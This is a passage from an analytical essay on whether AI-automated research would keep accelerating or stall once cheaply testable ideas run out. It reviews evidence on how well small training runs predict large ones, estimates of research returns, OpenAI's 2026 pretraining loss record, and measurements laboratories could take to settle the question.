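The choice of training data is the best-studied case. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how often comparing small models identified the better of two collections, as judged by the largest models' scores on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Comparing models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the large models' compute, identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, whereas guessing would get 50%.

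Many of the mistakes probably involved collections of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. Others may have involved crossovers, where one collection is worse for small models but better for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from curves fitted to several model sizes, and none led to better choices than a test at one size that used the same compute, even though testing several sizes should help show which collection is catching up. They saw frequent crossovers but could not easily separate them from noise.

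Changing how small models are scored helped more. These models get most hard questions wrong, so counting correct answers is a poor way to compare training data. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer. With this measure, they could predict which collection of training data would be better for the large model over 80% of the time on five benchmarks, using only 0.01% of the large model's compute. Two of the five were programming tests on which the usual scores of small models had been almost useless for prediction. The change did not help on two sets of mathematics problems.

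Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that training small models at much lower learning rates also makes them a better guide to large ones, without extra compute. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to keep the comparison fair, but a laboratory tunes its large model's settings to suit the data it has chosen. Even a slightly higher learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. Wang and colleagues tested 23 data recipes on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. When the small models used standard learning rates, the correlation between their rankings and the large models' was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92.

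The savings can also be much smaller. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes using small models to select training text for a model with 760 million parameters. Small models of every size selected text that was much better than a random sample, but the benefit began to fall once the small model used only a quarter of the large one's compute. Selecting the most useful parts of a collection may need larger tests than comparing whole collections does.

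All these studies stop at about a billion parameters. The largest runs in DataDecide took 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used. Some rankings would probably reverse at that larger scale, since at least one study has found that filtering text helps less as compute grows.

### Optimizers and their settings

An optimizer's advantage can shrink at model sizes far below the frontier. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported that some alternatives were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues attributed much of this gap to poor tuning, because changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe could make AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Against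 a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. From curves fitted to these results, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

An improvement that multiplies efficiency by 1.4 in small models but only 1.1 in large ones is worth 0.49 doublings of efficiency at the small scale and 0.14 at the large one. A laboratory that measured it only in small models would therefore overestimate its value, in doublings, by a factor of about 3.5. If gains typically shrank this much, small experiments would exaggerate how much progress the ideas they can test would deliver, and a growth spurt would end sooner than the laboratory expected.

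Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a different result. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they used a rule to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay, which keeps the model's weights from growing too large. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left both settings unchanged, the gain vanished as the models grew. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW in the largest model.

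Unsuitable settings in the larger models may therefore explain why earlier gains shrank. The two studies are hard to compare, however, because Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings with model size. They measured the 1.1-fold gain in models trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size, while Qiu and colleagues used the usual amount. Loss also falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute, which is as large as the gain itself. But if Qiu and colleagues are right, the test on a 190-million-parameter model already gave the correct result, and researchers needed a better rule for adjusting settings with model size more than they needed larger tests.

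Part of that rule comes from maximal update parameterization (μP), a method for adjusting the learning rate and some other settings as a model's layers get wider. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings in one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Tuning the large model directly would have taken more compute than a laboratory could provide.

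The method does not guarantee that choices of architecture, batch size (the amount of text in each training step) or training length will carry over. In the experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best learning rate stayed the same in wider models but fell in longer runs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of training, and that weight decay is mainly responsible for the learning rate carrying over after that. Developers had been using μP without fully understanding why it worked, which is a reason for caution about using it on models far larger than those they have tested.

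### Longer runs and new designs

Improvements that AI agents find in short training runs may not last in longer ones. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents used ten-minute runs to look for better ways to train a language model. The researchers then used the agents' programs to train models for an hour. The programs kept their advantage for four to five times the length of the original runs. One lost its lead after about 51 minutes, so some of its choices evidently suited a run of a particular length.

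A fivefold extension is useful, but the resulting runs are still far shorter than a weeks-long frontier training run. The ideas behind the programs may carry over better than the programs themselves. The researchers also collected ideas from many of the short searches and used them to guide a new search with one-hour runs, which produced better models.

Researchers can forecast results at larger scales when they keep the method the same and only add compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, used to lack reliable forecasts of this kind. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to training runs and correctly predicts the results of one that took 100,000 chip-hours. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs up to 100 times larger than the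 experiments behind them, in environments including the game Craftax. The choice of measure mattered here too, as an Elo score, a rating of the kind chess players use, was much more predictable than the average reward.

A laboratory can use these forecasts to estimate how well a known method will perform at larger scale. To choose between two new methods in the same way, it would need a series of runs of increasing size for each, because the method that does better in small runs may not do better in large ones.

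Researchers usually screen architectures in small models and confirm the best in larger ones. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of 16 AI researchers searched for new attention designs in models of about 150 million parameters. Only the best went on to a test at 1.3 billion, which took about 58 times as much compute. One group of tests, on finding information in realistic documents, was run only at the larger size, so a design that was excellent at this task but ordinary at the others would never have reached those tests.

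### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers described the same kind of automation that Davidson and Houlden assume, with 30 fast-thinking AI copies replacing each employee. In this scenario compute kept growing at its usual rate, which makes it more favourable to progress than one with fixed compute.

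Most of the five said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. They expected abundant labour to help small experiments more than large ones. Writing the code is often the slowest part of a small experiment, and automated researchers could do it quickly. Large experiments lose less time to bugs, because researchers usually fix most bugs in smaller runs first.

The five researchers all had direct experience of experimental work, but they disagreed widely about how much a laboratory could gain by running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible. One expected this to make experimental work 5% faster, another 15–20% faster, and a third ten times as fast. A fourth said that it "massively speeds things up". The fifth expected removing every bug to make experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and thought that running smaller experiments would help more.

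Their forecasts of overall progress also differed on whether the speed-up would shrink or grow over time. One researcher expected three years of normal progress to take 0.3 years and ten years of it to take three or four, which implies a pace ten times normal at first and about two to two and a half times normal afterwards. Another expected three years of progress to take two years and ten to take four or five, which implies a pace 1.5 times normal at first and between 2.3 and 3.5 times normal afterwards. Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are too few to show which pattern is more likely.

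The researchers also named work that needs little compute, including fine-tuning and scaffolding. Davidson similarly argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that isn't held back by large experiments. This is a good reason to expect many ideas that can be tested with little compute, but it is not evidence that small tests can replace large ones. Progress along such a route would also still slow if its ideas ran out.

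### Which ideas convert to cheap tests

Small tests work best when a gain is already visible at small scale and researchers know how to adjust the settings for a larger run. Most optimizers and many choices of data seem to meet these conditions, although small tests will sometimes pick the wrong option or exaggerate its value. Some architectures meet them too. For example, the transformer's lead over older designs was already visible, and growing, in small models.

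Ideas that require a capable model are harder to test. Ho and one of the interviewed researchers both gave the example of training on human feedback, which might not help a model as small as GPT-2. But such ideas require a certain level of ability, and better software reduces the compute needed to reach that level. A test that needs a model as good as GPT-2 has become hundreds of times cheaper since 2019, though partly because chips are cheaper. For these ideas, θ could be close to 1, in which case they would join the stock of cheaply testable ideas as software improved.

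The ideas that are hard to test with small experiments are those whose benefit depends on the size or length of the run, such as an architecture that performs better only in very large models. For these ideas, θ is 0 unless smaller runs show a trend that researchers can trust.

Even then, a laboratory does not need a separate large run to confirm every idea. Suppose 20 ideas do well in mid-sized tests and each has an 80% chance of helping at full scale. The laboratory could use all 20 in its next final training run, which it was going to pay for anyway. About 16 would help, and the model would probably improve overall unless one of the others did serious damage. The laboratory might not find out which ideas had failed, but it would get most of the benefit.

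Combining ideas in this way does not help with ideas that small tests have already rejected. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for ideas that look bad in small runs but good in large ones. The severity of a stall depends on how much of the remaining progress would have to come from these ideas.

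## How to tell a growth spurt from lasting acceleration

A growth spurt and a lasting acceleration follow almost the same curve at first. The table compares two laboratories with equally strong feedback and equally hard ideas (k = 1 and β = 0.5 in the growth-spurt model). The laboratory in the middle column uses 1% of its compute for a process that AI does not help improve, while the one in the right-hand column has no such process. Both growth rates start at 1.

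| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth rate in a spurt | Growth rate in a lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 5.66 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 8.00 |

After two doublings, the rates differ by less than 5%. That gap is too small to detect, because Ho's 80% range for the yearly pace of software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. After four doublings, the gap is more than 20%, but by then the spurt is close to its peak.

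### Breaks in the capability record

Public measures of AI capability are ambiguous in a similar way. Epoch AI compared how well several kinds of curve fit four of them. On three, the best fit was two straight lines, with the steeper one starting around when reasoning models appeared. That pattern suggests a single change of speed, whereas a feedback loop with r above 1 should make the line keep steepening. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

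Anthropic's models had a later break in their rate of improvement. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports, in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速*, that METR estimates these models have been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. One possible explanation is that coding agents have begun to speed up AI research. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled, once. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

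dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump would come from Mythos, a new and larger family of models. A larger model can raise capability without any improvement in research, so on this reading less of the speed-up is left for a feedback loop to explain.

A speed-up can also be temporary for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. By early 2026, the length of the tasks that AI can complete had begun to double every 3.5 months instead of every seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from that time, forecasts that the faster pace will not last, because it depends on growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning. A company can quite easily increase a small part of its compute budget tenfold, but it cannot keep doing so once that part has become most of the budget.

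### What past estimates of r average over

Capability curves combine the effects of software and chips. Estimates of r are meant to separate the two, but they can mix cheaply testable ideas with expensive ones. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 comes from data on people who were working on both kinds at once. With the illustrative values used earlier, an r of 1.9 for cheaply testable ideas and 0.5 for expensive ones also averages 1.2 if each kind supplies half of all progress. The same estimate therefore fits both a laboratory that will keep accelerating and one that will slow down when its cheaply testable ideas run out.

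Compute also grew throughout the period, which allowed more experiments. An estimate that counts only researchers attributes to them progress that also depended on those experiments. Ho and Whitfill argue that accounting for compute growth cuts the estimated returns to software research about threefold, to below 1.

A simple example shows how the cut can be that large. Suppose experiment compute doubled twice for every doubling of research staff, and that the two matter equally. Total research input then grew 1.5 times as fast as staff, so an estimate of the return based on staff alone has to be divided by 1.5. If compute stops growing, better software raises only the labour half of the input, which halves the feedback. Together, the two corrections divide r by three and would lower the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5.

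The result is very different if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, whose number has hardly grown. Half of the research input has then barely grown, so total input has grown only half as fast as staff, and the return on it is twice the estimate based on staff. Holding compute fixed then halves the feedback, which brings r back to 1.4. The correction could therefore be a factor of three or none at all, depending on which measure of compute is right, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine that from their data.

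Scale-dependent gains also inflate measured software progress while compute grows. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to have little effect on AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure progress every few months. In his invented example, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If training runs grew fourfold a year, the gain would rise by only about 5% in four months. But frequent measurement does not solve the averaging problem unless the company also records the resources each idea took to test.

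### Two calibrations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The product on the left plays the role of r when AI has only partly automated research. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have research staff and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points.

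A tripling of efficiency therefore adds about 7 points, and progress accelerates only if those 7 points at least triple research effort. To do that, each point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1 / 6.5, compounded continuously). Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points raise research effort about 1.9-fold, and the product is about 0.6 (6.5 × 0.09).

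They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they see the 9% rising and do not rule one out in the near future. The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of past software progress. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates they cite, holding the growth of research effort constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
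|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho, all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's estimate, 9% is already enough, but it isn't with either of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. Their estimates are more relevant to fixed compute because they show how much of the measured progress came with larger runs.

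It is also uncertain how fast research effort has grown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how much it spends on these agents. If the agents had made up 10% of research spending over those months, effort would have grown about 1.7 times as fast as the calibration assumes, and the threshold would be about 27% unless software progress had also sped up.

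The 9% estimate relies on self-reported productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times. Since a fourfold speed-up is two doublings and a twofold speed-up is one, the choice of report could double the estimate to more than 15%. More objective data also require interpretation. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this implies an individual speed-up of more than 2 times.

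The main gap in the calibration, for the depletion argument, is that it uses a single return to research for all ideas. AI could make researchers more and more productive while cheaply testable ideas run low. The 9% might then pass 15% at about the time the return to research fell below 1, which would move the threshold out of reach again.

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations, and whether it does depends on the lower of two returns. In 80% of simulations, the lower one is the return on making automated work more efficient, which has a central estimate of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The other is the return on widening the range of tasks that AI can do, and its interval is 0.60 to 8.22.

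The rate of efficiency progress is also the most uncertain input, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produce a lasting acceleration, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for everything else combined.

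These results are not evidence against a stall, because the model leaves out experiment compute. It also assumes that returns stay constant as AI advances, whereas the depletion argument is about returns that change. The central estimate is 1.07, so a reduction of only 7% to account for scarce experiments would bring the return below 1.

### The pretraining record

Pretraining is a good test of the argument because researchers often need large runs to find out whether a change to it works. If a shortage of these runs already limited progress, pretraining should have improved slowly in 2026 while agents made quick gains elsewhere. But progress in pretraining at OpenAI appears to have sped up.

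*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of how well its base models, which have only been pretrained, predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called the loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, which is a word or part of a word (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

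In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code.

The change is even larger when measured in effective compute, because under the usual power law each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. So if effective compute had been doubling once a year before the break, it would have to double at least seven times a year afterwards, growing more than a hundredfold each year.

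If most of that came from better software, it would be strong evidence against the idea that expensive tests slow progress in pretraining. AI may have helped, since 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI credits its coding agent, Codex, with contributing to insights about pretraining. In his post, Pachocki also raises the possibility of an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

However, the record does not separate gains due to software from gains due to chips. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that the company's available compute has grown significantly since 2025. Since neither the training compute nor the efficiency gain is known, the same fall in loss could come from much more compute or from a large gain in efficiency.

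gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a plausible account in which AI plays almost no part. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud, from about March 2026, then brought together two years of ordinary human research, and the company used chips it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat". The averages fit it fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model at 0.76 in 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. That is about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

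gw's account supports both sides of the argument about tests. OpenAI's researchers would have gone on finding useful improvements for two years without a successful large run to test them in, which suggests that small experiments were good enough. But the improvements would have shown up in OpenAI's best models only when the large runs worked, so a laboratory that could not enlarge its runs might have waited much longer for the full benefit.

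Some of the gain may also have come from ideas that take little compute to test. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so adding more code to the training data could lower that loss. Raschka mentions the share of code as the kind of unglamorous choice that may bring future gains. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better recipes in small models. If the same is true at OpenAI, fast progress in pretraining would not show that researchers had found a way to avoid tests that need a lot of compute.

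The measurements may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks unlikely, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the scores. This 2024 change could distort the slow part of the curve but would not by itself explain a break in 2026.

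Even a real acceleration in pretraining need not speed up research. The feedback loop depends on what finished models can do, and loss leaves out everything they learn after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, an author of the 2020 scaling rule and now Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses this drawback, among others, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes his company's own record. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the finished models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model, and finds that they had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

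In 2026, OpenAI's loss seems to have started falling seven times as fast, while two capability indices, one of them the ECI, stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the explanation, the gap is a reason not to treat the loss curve as a measure of the pace of AI progress.

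The record is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the depletion argument, that a lack of large experiments already keeps pretraining slow. But it is weak evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because OpenAI was adding chips the whole time.

### Measurements that would separate the hypotheses

Laboratories could learn much more from their own research logs. The table lists the predictions of each hypothesis, assuming that compute is fixed or that the analysis can correct for its growth.

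| Measurement | Growth spurt from depletion | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Gains sorted by test cost | Cheap ideas supply nearly all of the speed-up, then their gains fall | Gains from expensive ideas speed up too, or new cheap ideas keep appearing |
| Yield per cheap test, with the same researcher | Falls across the whole laboratory | Stays roughly level, or recovers without more chips |
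| Smallest run that gives a reliable verdict on the ideas adopted | Grows | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Progress lost when a team has half the compute | Small at first, then larger | Stays small |

Sorting gains by how much the underlying ideas cost to test would be the most useful for forecasting, because progress from ideas that are expensive to test would continue at roughly the same pace after the cheap ones ran out. Suppose a laboratory's software doubles eight times a year. If expensive ideas supply one of those doublings, progress could fall by seven-eighths when the cheap ideas run out, whereas it could fall by half if they supply four.

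Credit is hard to divide among different changes because their gains do not simply multiply. A laboratory could adapt the method that Patel and Han used to separate the effects of data from those of training recipes. Each quarter, it would save a snapshot of its methods, storing changes that took little compute to test separately from those that took a lot, and it would then train models with different combinations. Training models of several sizes would also show which gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for efficiency estimates of this kind.

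Measuring yield requires counting failures as well as successes. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but this could mean that researchers were testing more good ideas or that they needed more tests to find one. A laboratory could hold skill constant by rerunning the same model every few months on the latest version of the laboratory's code. Each batch of tests would need to be large. Karpathy's agent succeeded in one of every 35 tests, and at that rate 700 tests should produce 20 improvements. If the true rate then halved, the next 700 should produce 10, but a difference that small could arise by chance fairly often. With 2,800 tests in each batch, the expected counts would be 80 and 40, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

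A falling yield would also help distinguish depletion from a general shortage of experiment compute. In a shortage, tests that need little compute would still succeed as often as before, but the laboratory would have too few chips to run all the tests its researchers wanted.

The size of the run used to approve an idea is easy to record, but it can overstate how large a run was necessary, because laboratories with more chips tend to run larger tests whether or not they need them. A better record would include each idea's result at every size researchers tried, so that they could check later whether a run a tenth or a hundredth as large would have led to the same decision.

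That still leaves out ideas that researchers rejected after a small run, which are the ones the fourth premise depends on. A laboratory could test a random sample of them at larger scale. If it tested 20 of 1,000 rejected ideas and 2 worked, its best estimate would be that 100 of the 1,000 would have worked. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 320, so even this expensive trial would give only a rough answer.

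Cunningham and colleagues propose trials with randomized compute budgets, which would measure how far research depends on compute. Under the equation behind r, if compute changes while labour stays the same, the rate of progress varies as C^(λ × (1 − α)). With λ at 0.6, halving a team's compute slows progress by 8% when α is 0.8, the illustrative value for ideas that need little compute to test, and by 28% when α is 0.2, the value for ideas that need a lot. r falls below 1 when α drops below about 0.42, where the slowdown is 21%. A laboratory that repeated the trial every few months and saw the slowdown rise from 8% towards 21% would have reason to expect a stall, even if its overall pace had not yet begun to fall.

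Such a trial would have to limit a team's total compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of the compute to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A limit on one kind of run would mostly show how quickly researchers find other uses for the chips. Teams in a trial would also have to avoid copying each other's discoveries, or the team with fewer chips would seem to need chips less than it did.
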